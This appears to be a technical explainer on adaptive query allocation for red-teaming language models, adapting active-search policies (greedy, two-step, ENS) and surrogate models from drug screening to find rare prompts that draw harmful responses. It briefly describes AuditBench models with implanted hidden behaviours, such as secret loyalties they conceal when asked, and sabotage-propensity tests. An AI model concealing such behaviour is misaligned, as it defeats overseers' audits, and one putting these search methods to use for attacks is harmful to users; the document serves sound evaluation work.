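# Adaptive query allocation for finding harmful model behaviour

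## The search problem and the random-sampling baseline

Adaptive query allocation is a way of testing language models in which the tester uses the results so far to decide which prompt to try next, and how often. AI developers, outside evaluators and government institutes test models by sending them prompts and checking whether the responses are harmful, for example because they give practical help with a crime or encourage self-harm. Current models answer most such prompts harmlessly, so testers have to send many prompts or choose them well to find the exceptions. Generating and judging each response both take resources.

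Drug discovery researchers faced a similar problem earlier. Their libraries of chemical compounds are large, few of the compounds do anything useful, and every laboratory test costs money. One family of methods, called active search, chooses queries one after another to find as many members of a rare class as possible within a budget. Whether these methods are worth applying to prompts depends first on how badly a tester does by picking prompts at random.

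### The parts of the problem

A search starts from a *pool*, the set of candidate prompts. A prompt is a *positive* if it draws a harmful response from the *tested model*, and the *prevalence* is the share of positives in the pool. The tester doesn't know in advance which prompts are positives. Checking a prompt takes one query, in which the tested model responds and a *judge*, either a person or another model, labels the response harmful or not. The *budget* is the number of queries, or the amount of money, available for the whole search.

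An adaptive search also needs a *surrogate* and a *policy*. The surrogate is a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts, from past results, how likely an untried prompt is to be positive. The policy is the rule for choosing the next query based on those predictions and the remaining budget. Random sampling is also a policy, but it doesn't need a surrogate.

Prevalence depends on the combination of pool, tested model and judge. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, tested BlenderBot-3B, an older chatbot, with 20,000 random prompts from each of several pools. Using the same judge, they found that 0.8% of the prompts drawn from a pool of a million written by a language model were positive, compared with 25.2% of those drawn from a pool of adversarial chatbot conversations.

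For a recent model the figures can be much lower. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report released with the model in September 2026, covers clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. About 5.3% of the responses were harmful without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the user's text), and about 0.5% were harmful with the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site. For child-safety requests the rate was 0.1% even without a system prompt. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the responses counted as harmful discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. A more lenient judge would have counted fewer responses as harmful, leaving fewer for a search to find.

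Careful query allocation is worthwhile when trying every prompt would be expensive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At that price, a 200-token prompt with a 1,000-token response costs about four cents. One pass over 10,000 prompts costs about $420, so a tester with a pool of that size and a cheap automated judge could try them all. A single pass over a million prompts costs about $42,000, as does sampling 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Human judges and long simulated conversations add to the cost.

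Rare failures are worth the effort of finding because people use the models at large scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. On average, the model produces one harmful output a day.

### Red teaming and auditing

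Testers build their pools for two activities, red teaming and auditing. In red teaming, they act as attackers and fill the pool with inputs meant to provoke harmful behaviour. In auditing, they look for undesired tendencies in ordinary or simulated use, such as deceiving or flattering the user.

Asking a model about a tendency may not reveal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for practising audits, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked directly, so an auditor has to elicit it some other way. Much of this work is now automated. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model converses with the tested model, playing the users and simulating the tools, and a judge model then scores the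 transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for a propensity to sabotage AI research. In this kind of search, the pool consists of scenarios, and each query is a whole conversation.

A positive rate also means different things in auditing and red teaming. If an audit resembles ordinary use closely enough, the rate at which a tendency appears is a finding about the model, whereas the rate in a red-teaming pool mostly reflects how hard the pool's writers tried. The boundary is loose, though. *ANCHOR* (2026) is an auditing framework, but its auditor plays a malicious user trying to bring about a catastrophe, which most people would call red teaming. The same search arithmetic applies to both activities.

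### What random sampling finds

If a pool of 10,000 prompts contains 100 positives, a tester who picks prompts at random has a 1% chance of finding a positive with each query. With a budget of 500 queries, the tester will find 500 × 100 / 10,000 = 5 positives on average. The number found varies considerably by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so repeated tests would usually find between one and nine.

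With only 10 positives in the pool, the expected number found falls to 0.5. The sample covers 5% of the pool, so it misses any given positive with probability 0.95 and all ten with probability of about 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 40%.

| Pool of 10,000 prompts, random choice | 100 positives | 10 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected finds in 500 queries | 5 | 0.5 |
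| Chance of at least one find in 500 queries | 99.4% | 40% |
| Average number of queries up to the first find | 99 | 909 |
| Queries needed for a 95% chance of a find | about 300 | about 2,600 |

Ten positives in 10,000 is the same 0.1% rate that Anthropic measured on child-safety requests, so testers of current models face the situation in the right-hand column.

At any prevalence, a random sample of 5% of the pool finds 5% of the positives on average, so the tester has to query half the pool to find half of them. An empty result is also weak evidence of safety. If 500 random queries find no positives, the tester can rule out a prevalence much above 0.6% but little else, because a pool with 58 positives would still produce that result about one time in twenty.

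The usual measure of a policy is *lift*, the positive rate among the items it chooses divided by the rate under random choice. When the budget exceeds the number of positives, the maximum lift is the size of the pool divided by the budget. In the example, a perfect policy would find all 100 positives with its 500 queries, a rate of 20% against 1%, for a lift of 20.

### Many positives, many kinds, or a rate

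Random sampling looks poor in that table because the table counts finds, but a tester may have a different aim. In *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) showed how much the choice of aim changes which queries are worth making. They gave each aim its own utility, the quantity a policy tries to maximise. For active search, the utility is the number of positives found, Σ*yᵢ*, where *yᵢ* is 1 if query *i* hits a positive and 0 otherwise. For what they call active surveying, which estimates the share of positives, the utility is the negative of the variance of the estimated number of positives in the pool, so a query is useful only if its answer narrows that estimate.

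They tried both policies on a toy problem with 250 points scattered over a square and the positives near the four corners and the centre. Starting from one known positive, each policy chose ten more points. The search policy's choices clustered where it had learned that positives lay. The surveying policy avoided the corners, because labels there carried little information about the rest of the square.

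Their larger experiment shows why a tester cannot treat the hit rate of a search as the prevalence. The pool held 38,079 scientific papers, and the positives were the 2,198 from one machine-learning conference. Random choice would find about 29 positives in 500 queries. The greedy policy, which always queries the item currently most likely to be positive, found 167 on average. A third of the papers it chose were positive, compared with less than 6% of the pool, so its hit rate would overestimate the prevalence by a factor of nearly six. A random sample does give an unbiased estimate. For example, if 5 of 500 randomly chosen items were positive, the estimated prevalence would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%.

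Language models show the same split between estimating the overall rate of harmful responses and finding the prompts that produce them. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts through two small open models, with 5 responses per prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of harmful responses was 7.50% in the small run and 7.54% in the large one, but the number of prompts with at least one harmful response doubled from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. The small run was enough to estimate the overall rate for each model, but it missed more than half of the failing prompts.

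Finding many *kinds* of positive is another aim. Suppose 90 of the 100 positives in the example are rewordings that expose one weakness, and the other ten each expose a different one. Once a policy that maximises the count finds the large group, it will stay there until the group runs out, which is correct under its own utility. But the developer who has to repair the model learns little from the last 80 rewordings. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) makes this point about science in general, where a discovery in a new region may be worth more than the hundredth in a region that researchers have covered densely. Lee and colleagues address this concern by defining red teaming as finding as many positives as possible subject to a limit on how far their wordings overlap.

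### From compounds to prompts

Drug developers look for starting points by high-throughput screening, in which machines test a large library of compounds against a biological target. In *Changing the HTS Paradigm*, Dreiman, Bictash and colleagues (2020) report that typically fewer than 1% of compounds are hits, that one test often costs more than $1.50, and that a whole campaign can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They replayed old screening data in rounds, using the results of each round to choose most of the compounds for the next. After screening 35% of the library, they had found a median of 78% of the active compounds, a little over twice what random choice would find. This result is better than it sounds, because even finding every active compound by that point would be only about 2.9 times as good as random choice.

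Smaller budgets leave more room to improve on random sampling. In *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) ran searches for 120 classes of active compound. Each search had a budget of 500 queries and a pool of between 200 and 1,488 actives mixed with 100,000 other compounds. Random choice would find between one and about seven actives. Starting from a single known active, the greedy policy found 289 on average with one of the two chemical descriptions they tried. The set-up may exaggerate this gap, because the actives came from one database and the presumed inactives were drawn at random from another, so the two groups were perhaps easier to tell apart than in a working library.

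The parts of such a search line up with those of a search over prompts.

| Drug screening | Testing a language model |
|---|---|
| Library of compounds | Pool of prompts |
| Active compound | Prompt that draws a harmful response |
| Assay, the laboratory test of one compound | One response, with the judge's label |
| Chemical fingerprint | Text embedding |
| Cost of a test | Cost of a response and its judgment |

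The row on fingerprints and embeddings matters most. *Target enhanced 2D similarity search by using explicit biological activity annotations* describes a chemical fingerprint as a fixed-length string of bits, each showing whether the molecule has a particular structural feature. Chemists use fingerprints because molecules with similar structures tend to act alike. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If similar prompts also tend to fail alike, one harmful response raises the estimated chance that nearby prompts will fail, and a surrogate can learn this pattern. Otherwise, no policy will beat random sampling. Broadwater and Broadwater found that prompts close in meaning to known failures failed more often than the rest, which gives the correspondence some support.

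Standard active search assumes that one query settles whether an item is positive, but a language model's responses vary from one sample to the next. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them when it took the most likely word at every step, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. Judges also make mistakes. The automated judge that Broadwater and Broadwater used agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses, and when positives are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true ones.

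The pool also differs. A chemist can enlarge a library by buying from a catalogue, whereas a tester can write new prompts, and Lee and colleagues found positives outside their pools by swapping a few words in existing prompts. The last difference, parallel querying, is a matter of degree. Screening machines already process 96 or more compounds at a time, but Dreiman and colleagues thought a laboratory could manage only about three rounds without much extra work. A tester can send thousands of prompts at once and start another round as soon as the labels are in. The number of rounds is then a trade-off between time and positives found, because the tester chooses all the prompts in a round before seeing any of their results.

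## Policies that look beyond the next query

Suppose a tester has three queries left. One candidate prompt has a 40% chance of drawing a harmful response and resembles nothing else in the pool. Another has a 30% chance, but it belongs to a family of rewordings that will probably all succeed or all fail. A greedy policy chooses the first prompt because it is more likely to succeed. The second may still be the better choice, because if it succeeds, the tester can use the other two queries on its rewordings, which will probably succeed too. A *nonmyopic* policy counts this later benefit when it scores a prompt.

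Most of the theory comes from Roman Garnett, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, and a small group of co-authors. They tested their policies on scientific papers, alloys and drug compounds.

### The optimal policy

The goal is still to find as many positives as possible within the query budget. Garnett and colleagues derived the policy with the highest expected number of positives by working backwards from the last query.

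With one query left, the tester should choose the item most likely to be positive, because the result can't improve any later choice. With two left, a candidate's value is its own probability of being positive plus the probability that the best remaining item is positive once the tester has seen the candidate's label, averaged over the two possible labels. The same reasoning extends to three or more queries.

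To write this down, let *D* stand for the results so far and *p*(*x* | *D*) for the surrogate's probability that item *x* is positive. Let *V*ₖ(*D*) be the expected number of positives from the next *k* queries if the tester makes every choice optimally. Then *V*₀ = 0, and

*V*ₖ(*D*) = the maximum over *x* of
*p*(*x* | *D*) + *p*(*x* | *D*) · *V*ₖ₋₁(*D* with *x* positive) + [1 − *p*(*x* | *D*)] · *V*ₖ₋₁(*D* with *x* negative).

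This is a Bellman equation, the standard recursion for planning a series of decisions. Its first term is the immediate gain, which is at most 1, and its second is the value of the later queries, which can be as large as *k* − 1. Early in a search, the second term therefore makes up most of the total, and an item with a low probability can be the best choice if its label would be informative. The balance shifts towards immediate gains as the budget runs down, without a parameter to control the shift.

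Planning this way takes a lot of computation. To score one candidate, a program has to consider both possible labels, every item the tester might query next after each label, both labels of that item, and so on to the end of the budget. With *n* untried items, each extra query multiplies the work by about 2*n*, so planning *k* queries takes roughly (2*n*)ᵏ steps. For three queries from a pool of 10,000 prompts, that is about eight trillion steps.

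Garnett and colleagues timed the calculation on their pool of 38,079 papers. Choosing a single item by looking two queries ahead took 166 seconds. They estimated that looking three queries ahead would take 146 days, and four about 30,500 years. They then found a way to skip most of the items. If a negative result never raises another item's probability, and a positive result raises it only by a limited amount, the program can calculate the highest score each item could reach and skip any item that can't match a score already found. This cut the times to 0.2 seconds, 15 seconds and about 12 minutes respectively, but planning a budget of 500 queries was still infeasible.

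### Planning as if the budget were short

The usual workaround is to plan as if the search ended sooner than it does. Under the greedy policy, the tester treats every query as the last one. Under the *two-step policy*, the tester plans as if two queries were left, makes one, updates the surrogate and repeats.

Garnett and colleagues used a pool of three items to show the value of looking one query further ahead. Two of the items always have the same label and are positive with probability ε. The third is independent of them and has a slightly higher probability, δ. With two queries, the greedy policy tests the independent item and then one of the pair, so it finds ε + δ positives on average. The two-step policy tests one of the pair first. If that item is positive, the policy tests the other, which must also be positive. Otherwise, it tests the independent item. It finds 2ε + (1 − ε)δ positives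 on average, which is ε(1 − δ) more than the greedy policy.

The difference can be far larger in a bigger pool. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 unrelated items, each with a 1% chance of being positive, and 1,000 groups of 1,000 items. All items in a group share one label, and each group has a 0.99% chance of being positive. The budget is 1,000 queries. The greedy policy spends all of them on the unrelated items, because 1% is more than 0.99%, and finds 10 positives on average. The two-step policy tests one item per group until it finds a positive, which takes about 100 queries. It then spends the rest of the budget on that group and finds about 900 positives.

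A two-step policy has a similar limitation, because it treats a group of two the same as a group of a thousand. Garnett and colleagues proved that for any fixed horizon, there are pools in which a policy that looks further ahead finds more positives by an arbitrarily large factor. Their pools mix small groups with large ones that are slightly less likely to be positive, and the policy with the shorter horizon keeps choosing the small groups.

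### Efficient nonmyopic search

*Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2017) introduced a computationally tractable policy that accounts for the whole remaining query budget. The policy, *efficient nonmyopic search* (ENS), scores each candidate as if the tester would query it now, see its label, and then use all the remaining queries in a single batch.

The batch assumption removes the expensive part of the recursion. A tester who commits to *k* − 1 items at once cannot use the label of one to choose another. The expected number of positives in the batch is then the sum of the items' probabilities. This is true even when the items are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. The best batch therefore consists of the *k* − 1 items with the highest probabilities. Putting their sum in place of *V*ₖ₋₁ gives the ENS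 score:

score(*x*) = *p*(*x* | *D*) + *p*(*x* | *D*) · *T*(*D* with *x* positive) + [1 − *p*(*x* | *D*)] · *T*(*D* with *x* negative),

where *T* is the sum of the *k* − 1 highest probabilities among the other untried items, after the surrogate has taken the new label into account. In words, the score is the probability that the next item is positive, plus the expected sum of the highest remaining probabilities after its label is known.

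The tester queries the item with the highest score, updates the surrogate and recalculates every score with one fewer query remaining. The batch is used only to calculate the scores and is never queried as a batch. If an item is unrelated to the rest of the pool, its label doesn't change the other probabilities, so it gets credit only for its own chance of being positive. An item with many closely related items gets more credit, because a positive label would raise many of their probabilities into the top *k* − 1.

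ENS matches the optimal policy on the last two queries, because a batch of one item is the same as a single query. Earlier in the search, it tends to undervalue future queries, because a tester who sees each result before choosing again does at least as well as one who commits to a batch. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2020), describes ENS as maximising a lower bound on the true expected count, one much tighter than short-horizon planning provides.

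The computation per query grows roughly with the square of the pool size, or more slowly if each label affects only a few neighbouring items. In the drug searches, Jiang's program could skip about 93% of the compounds at each step, which cut a typical run from about a day to about an hour. For still larger pools, Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (*Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, 2024) trained a small neural network to imitate the choices of ENS. They used it on pools of several million items, though it found slightly fewer positives.

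### A worked example

The choice at the start of this section is small enough to work out in full. Three queries remain. The pool has five independent prompts, each with a 0.4 chance of being positive, and a family of five perfectly correlated prompts, with a 0.3 chance that all five are positive and otherwise none are.

The greedy policy queries three independent prompts, whatever the results, because 0.4 is always more than 0.3. The expected count is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

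If the tester tries one of the family first, the calculation has three parts:

- The prompt itself contributes 0.3.
- With probability 0.3 it is positive. The next two queries then go to its relatives and are certain to succeed, which contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.
- With probability 0.7 it is negative. The next two queries go to independent prompts, which contributes 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

The total is 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.46, or about 22% more than under the greedy policy. This is also the ENS score of a family member. An independent prompt has an ENS score of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so ENS starts with the family. The ENS score leaves out the tester's option to switch to the family with two queries left, which raises the true value of starting with an independent prompt to 1.28. That is still below 1.46, so the optimal policy also starts with the family.

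The preference reverses at the last query. If the tester still hasn't tried the family, one of its members is worth 0.3 and an independent prompt 0.4, so ENS and the greedy policy both choose the independent prompt.

More generally, the family is worth trying first whenever its chance of being positive exceeds 0.4 / (*k* − 0.4(*k* − 1)), where *k* is the number of queries left.

| Queries left | Smallest chance at which the family is worth trying first |
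|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.12 |

The two-step policy uses the 0.25 threshold however many queries remain. If the family's chance were 0.2, ENS would still try it with three queries left, but the two-step policy would not. With 100 queries left, and 100 prompts of each kind, the ENS threshold falls to 0.007. A tester with a large query budget can therefore reasonably try prompts that are unlikely to succeed, provided that one success would lead to many more.

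Starting with the family gives a higher average but also a higher chance of finding nothing in the three queries, 25% compared with 22% under the greedy policy. A tester who needs only one example of a failure, say to show that a safeguard can be broken, would do better with the greedy policy in this case.

### Why no fast policy comes with a guarantee

ENS is an approximation, and neither it nor any other practical policy can guarantee finding a fixed fraction, such as half, of the positives that the optimal policy would find on average. Jiang and colleagues proved this for every policy whose computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the pool, even when the surrogate is perfectly accurate.

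The proof uses pools that each contain a large number of equal-sized groups. All the items in a group share one label, and exactly one group, the hidden treasure, is positive. A "secret set" of other items encodes in binary which group is the treasure. These secret items are mixed with a vast number of irrelevant ones that have the same probability of being positive, and no single label reveals which items are secret. Each binary digit depends on several secret items together, so a tester who has seen all but one of the items needed for a digit knows no more about the treasure than at the start.

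The formulas in Jiang's thesis can be applied to a pool of 4.3 billion items that includes 65,536 groups of 256 items and a secret set of 128 items, with a budget of 256 queries. Before its first query, a policy with unlimited computing power can go through every combination of four isolated items and calculate whether four positive labels would change the surrogate's prediction for one of the groups. Only secret items can have that effect, so the policy can identify the secret set this way, using about 10³⁷ calculations. The tester then uses 128 queries to read the secret set and the other 128 to collect the treasure. The expected count is about 165, and the optimal policy does at least as well.

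A program with a realistic amount of computing time has almost no chance of finding the right combination. It is left with the isolated items, 29% of which are positive, and its expected count is about 75. As pools of the same design get larger, the share of isolated items that are positive shrinks, and the ratio between the two counts falls towards zero.

A pool of prompts is unlikely to behave like these pools. Jiang calls the dependence between their items very atypical and points to the opposite extreme, a pool in which no item carries information about any other. If all the items in that pool are equally likely to be positive, random choice is optimal. Realistic pools lie between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't show how well ENS does on them, so that has to be tested experimentally.

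### Experiments on points, papers, alloys and compounds

In their simplest experiment, Jiang and colleagues enlarged the toy problem from the previous section to 500 random points in a square with sides of length 1. Points within 0.25 of the centre or a corner were positive. Each policy started from one known positive at the centre and chose 200 more points. They repeated this 100 times. The two-step policy collected the positives around the centre and hardly ever reached the corners. ENS spent much of its first hundred queries around the edge of the central cluster and in some of the corners, and left many of the safest choices near the centre for the second hundred. On average, ENS found about 40 more positives than the two-step policy.

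Positives covered about 39% of the square, so random choice would have found about 79 of them. This is very different from searching for rare failures. The size of the gain also depended on the set-up. In *Efficient nonmyopic active search*, a 2016 workshop version of the work, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues gave the policies one known negative as well as the central positive at the start, and the gain was about 20.

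The experiments on real data used three kinds of pool. The citation pool was an updated version of the one Garnett and colleagues used, with 2,190 positives among 39,788 papers. The alloy pool contained 118,678 alloys, and its positives were the 4,746 (4%) known to form metallic glass, a strong and wear-resistant material. The drug pools came from the 120 searches for active compounds in the previous section, each run with two chemical fingerprints, ECFP4 and GpiDAPH3. Every search began with one randomly chosen positive, and the researchers ran each search 20 times. The surrogate estimated an item's probability from the labels of its nearest neighbours.

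The table gives the average number of positives found. The figures for random choice follow from the prevalence. For the alloys, 900 × 4,746 / 118,678 = 36. The drug pools held an average of 518 actives among 100,518 compounds, which gives 500 × 518 / 100,518 = 2.6.

| Pool | Queries | Random choice | Greedy | Two-step | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 500 | 28 | 141 | 155 | 189 |
| Alloys | 900 | 36 | 798 | 802 | 815 |
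| Drugs, ECFP4 | 500 | 2.6 | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Drugs, GpiDAPH3 | 500 | 2.6 | 255 | 261 | 276 |

ENS found the most positives in every row, but most of its gain over random choice came from using a surrogate to separate promising items from unpromising ones, and a smaller part came from looking ahead. Greedy selection with the same surrogate accounts for 98% of the gain on the alloys, 95% and 92% on the drug pools, and 70% on the citations. With the ECFP4 fingerprint, the greedy policy found about 112 times as many actives as random choice would, and ENS about 117 times as many.

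Looking beyond the next query can still bring a worthwhile gain. On the citation pool, ENS found 34% more positives than the greedy policy, compared with 2% more on the alloys, probably because the greedy policy left more room for improvement on the citations. Only 28% of its citation queries were hits, whereas 89% of its 900 alloy queries were, so no policy could have found more than 102 additional positives on the alloys. The citation results also vary between experiments. In earlier experiments by Garnett and colleagues, on a slightly different version of the same pool, the greedy policy found 167 positives, the two-step policy 180 and a three-step policy 187, averaged over ten runs. The greedy result thus differed by 26 positives between two nearly identical experiments, which is more than half of ENS's advantage over the greedy policy.

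On the drug pools, ENS has a small but statistically significant advantage over the two-step policy. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 2.0 to 8.6 compounds for ECFP4 and 11.2 to 18.4 for GpiDAPH3.

#### Exploration without a plan

Jiang tested several simpler schemes that set aside part of the budget for exploration and used the rest greedily, and they did badly. One policy chose at random for the first half of the budget and greedily for the second half. It found between 26% and 46% fewer positives than the purely greedy policy on the four rows of the table. On the alloys, for instance, it found 427 positives, while the greedy policy found 798.

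In another scheme, Jiang gave the surrogate the labels of a random 5% of each drug pool, about 5,000 compounds, and then queried the 500 compounds with the highest predicted probability. This found 189 actives with ECFP4 and 134 with GpiDAPH3, well below the greedy policy, even though the surrogate had ten times as many labels to learn from before the search began. A random 5% of an average drug pool contains only about 26 actives, and the greedy policy, which learns mostly from the positives it finds, finds them much faster.

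More refined schemes did somewhat better. Jiang queried the items the surrogate was least sure about for the first part of the budget, then switched to greedy choice. With the best of nine switching points, this came close to the two-step policy on the citations, but it had no advantage on the alloys or the drugs. A rule that added a bonus for uncertainty to each item's probability never beat the two-step policy, and on the ECFP4 searches its results improved steadily as the bonus shrank to zero. ENS also explores, but only where a positive result would raise enough other probabilities to make the query worthwhile within the budget. Testers who add a fixed share of random prompts to a search should not expect the same effect.

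#### The cost of stopping early

ENS finds less at first because it uses its early queries to explore. On the citation data, it was behind the greedy and two-step policies for about the first 80 of its 500 queries. On the drug pools, it switched from exploring to collecting after 100 to 200 queries.

The alloy searches show how this depends on the planned budget. After 100 queries, ENS had found an average of 94.5 positives when its budget was 100 and 89.0 when its budget was 900, while the greedy policy had found 90.8. With the budget of 900, ENS was still three positives behind the greedy policy after 300 queries, but three ahead after 500. If there is a real chance that the search will end early, because a model's release date moves or the funding is redirected, the tester should set the budget to the number of queries they are sure they can run. With a higher budget, ENS explores more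 at the start, and the search may end before that exploration leads to more positives.

### When the surrogate is wrong

Jiang and colleagues warn that nonmyopic policies depend crucially on a correct model, and that looking ahead might hurt if the model is wrong. Jiang's thesis adds that this dependence grows with the length of the lookahead. A greedy policy uses only the current probabilities. ENS also uses the surrogate's predictions of how those probabilities would change after unseen labels, so it can go wrong in more ways.

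In the worked example, suppose the surrogate models the family of five prompts as perfectly correlated, but they are actually independent, each with a 0.3 chance of a positive. The tester starts with a family member as before. If the result is negative, the tester uses the other two queries on the 0.4 prompts. If it is positive, the tester stays with the family until a query fails, because the surrogate predicts certain success. The expected number of positives is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 1.06, where 0.67 is the expected number from the last two queries after an initial positive. The greedy policy still gets 1.2 because it doesn't use the correlation. Looking ahead therefore gains 0.26 positives if the surrogate is right about the family and loses 0.14 if it is wrong, so in this example it is worthwhile if the surrogate is right at least 35% of the time.

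Those odds are fairly forgiving, and the experiments on real data support this. ENS did better on all of those pools, even though a nearest-neighbour surrogate describes chemistry and citation habits only crudely. Prompts could be harder, because two prompts with similar meanings may get quite different responses from a model that has learned to refuse one of them. A surrogate that relies on similarity would then infer families where there are none.

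The labels are also less reliable, because a prompt may draw a harmful response only some of the time. If a family has a 30% chance of being positive, and every prompt in a positive family draws a harmful response half the time, one harmless response lowers that chance to about 18%. A surrogate that treats the label as certain lowers it to zero, so the tester abandons a family that may still be the best choice in the pool.

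### The lack of a direct test on prompts

No published study appears to have tested ENS on language-model prompts. Several lines of work come near it in one respect or another.

Broadwater and Broadwater face the most similar decision. After sampling a few responses to every prompt, they rank the prompts that have not yet failed and sample the most promising ones further under a fixed budget. Their ranking uses the early results and the structure that prompts share, which is the kind of information a surrogate for ENS would need. They do not calculate how much one result would help with later choices.

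*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses the term "active search" for a different task. Its goal is to find one response that passes a resource-intensive check, while using the fewest total resources to generate, score and check candidates. The search stops at the first success, so there is no added benefit in choosing an item that would lead to many others.

In *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues treat writing a test case as a planning problem. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that explores possible sequences of moves by simulation, with a language model predicting where each move would lead. They plan how to build one test case step by step, whereas ENS plans how to divide a budget over a pool of finished test cases.

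ENS could first be tested without any new queries to a model. Broadwater and Broadwater already have the judged responses from their larger run, in which 5.1% of prompts produced failures on Gemma 3n E4B, close to the 5.5% prevalence in the citation pool. Replaying random, greedy, two-step and ENS searches over stored results like these would show how much of the gain seen with papers and compounds carries over to prompts, and whether looking ahead adds to it.

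## Surrogate models of harm likelihood

In the searches for papers, alloys and drugs, most of the gain over random choice came from the surrogate. A tester who wants similar gains with prompts therefore needs a surrogate that can predict which untried prompts will lead to harmful responses.

### What a surrogate has to provide

A surrogate can only use features that the tester knows before the query, such as the prompt's wording, its text embedding, a rating of how offensive the prompt itself is, and the results of other models on the same prompt. Features of the response are only available after the query. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that harmful responses fall in largely different regions of the output space from refusals, which helps a judge sort responses but doesn't help a tester choose the next prompt.

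The surrogate must output a probability, or something the tester can convert into one. The greedy policy only needs the prompts in the right order, but ENS compares sums of probabilities, so inaccurate probabilities can make it choose badly even when the order is right.

The surrogate should also represent how much evidence supports each estimate. Suppose it gives two prompts a 10% probability of eliciting harmful behaviour, one unlike anything the tester has tried and the other similar to forty prompts with known results. One new result could change the first estimate a lot but the second very little. A nonmyopic policy uses this difference to decide where to explore.

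### Counting labelled neighbours

The simplest surrogate in active search is the *k-nearest-neighbour model*. For each item, a program lists the *k* most similar items in the pool. Garnett and colleagues then estimate the item's probability from the neighbours that already have labels:

*p*(*x* | *D*) = (γ + positives among the labelled neighbours) / (1 + number of labelled neighbours).

They used 50 neighbours for scientific papers, and Jiang and colleagues used 100 for drug compounds. The similarity of two compounds is the number of structural features they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. For prompts, a tester could compare embeddings instead.

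The constant γ is the probability the model assigns to an item with no labelled neighbours. Garnett and colleagues set it to 0.1. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* describes it as a prior belief about prevalence.

| Results among the prompt's neighbours | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1 / 1 = 0.10 |
| 1 negative | 0.1 / 2 = 0.05 |
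| 1 positive | 1.1 / 2 = 0.55 |
| 1 positive, 1 negative | 1.1 / 3 = 0.37 |
| 1 positive, 4 negatives | 1.1 / 6 = 0.18 |
| 4 positives, 36 negatives | 4.1 / 41 = 0.10 |

The more uncertain an estimate is, the further the next result moves it, although the model has no separate measure of uncertainty. The first and last rows both give 10%, but one more positive neighbour would raise the first to 55% and the last only to 12%, so ENS can distinguish the two prompts.

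This surrogate takes very little computation because the program finds the neighbours once, and each new label affects only the few items that have the labelled one on their list. A negative label never raises another item's probability, which is one of the conditions for skipping most candidates. One drawback is that the fiftieth neighbour counts as much as the first. Classic similarity search in chemistry avoids this by averaging the labels of known compounds, weighted by each compound's similarity to the candidate, as *Context-enriched molecule representations improve few-shot drug discovery* (2023) describes. Garnett and colleagues note that their formula can also use weights.

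The choice of prior needs more care when harm is rare. If the tester sets γ to a prevalence of 0.1%, one positive neighbour raises a prompt's probability from 0.1% to 50%, because the 1 in the denominator gives the prior the weight of a single result. If the prior had the weight of 20 results, the same positive would raise the probability to (20 × 0.001 + 1) / 21, or about 5%. The right weight depends on how often neighbouring prompts both elicit harm, which a tester can estimate from earlier tests.

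### A Gaussian process over text embeddings

A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown scores of all prompts as jointly normally distributed. Its prior mean μ(*x*) is the expected score of prompt *x* before any results, and its *kernel* *k*(*x*, *x*′) is the covariance between the scores of prompts *x* and *x*′. With a typical kernel, the covariance is high when the prompts' embeddings are close and falls towards zero as they move apart.

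Let *X* be the prompts already tried and **y** their scores. The predicted score of an untried prompt is the posterior mean

*m*(*x*) = μ(*x*) + *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ (**y** − μ(*X*)),

and its posterior variance is

*v*(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − *k*(*x*, *X*) *K*⁻¹ *k*(*X*, *x*).

Here *K* is the covariance matrix of the tried prompts, with a noise variance added on the diagonal because a second response to the same prompt might score differently. The mean formula adds a share of each difference between observed and expected scores to the predictions for related prompts. The variance formula subtracts the uncertainty that the results have removed.

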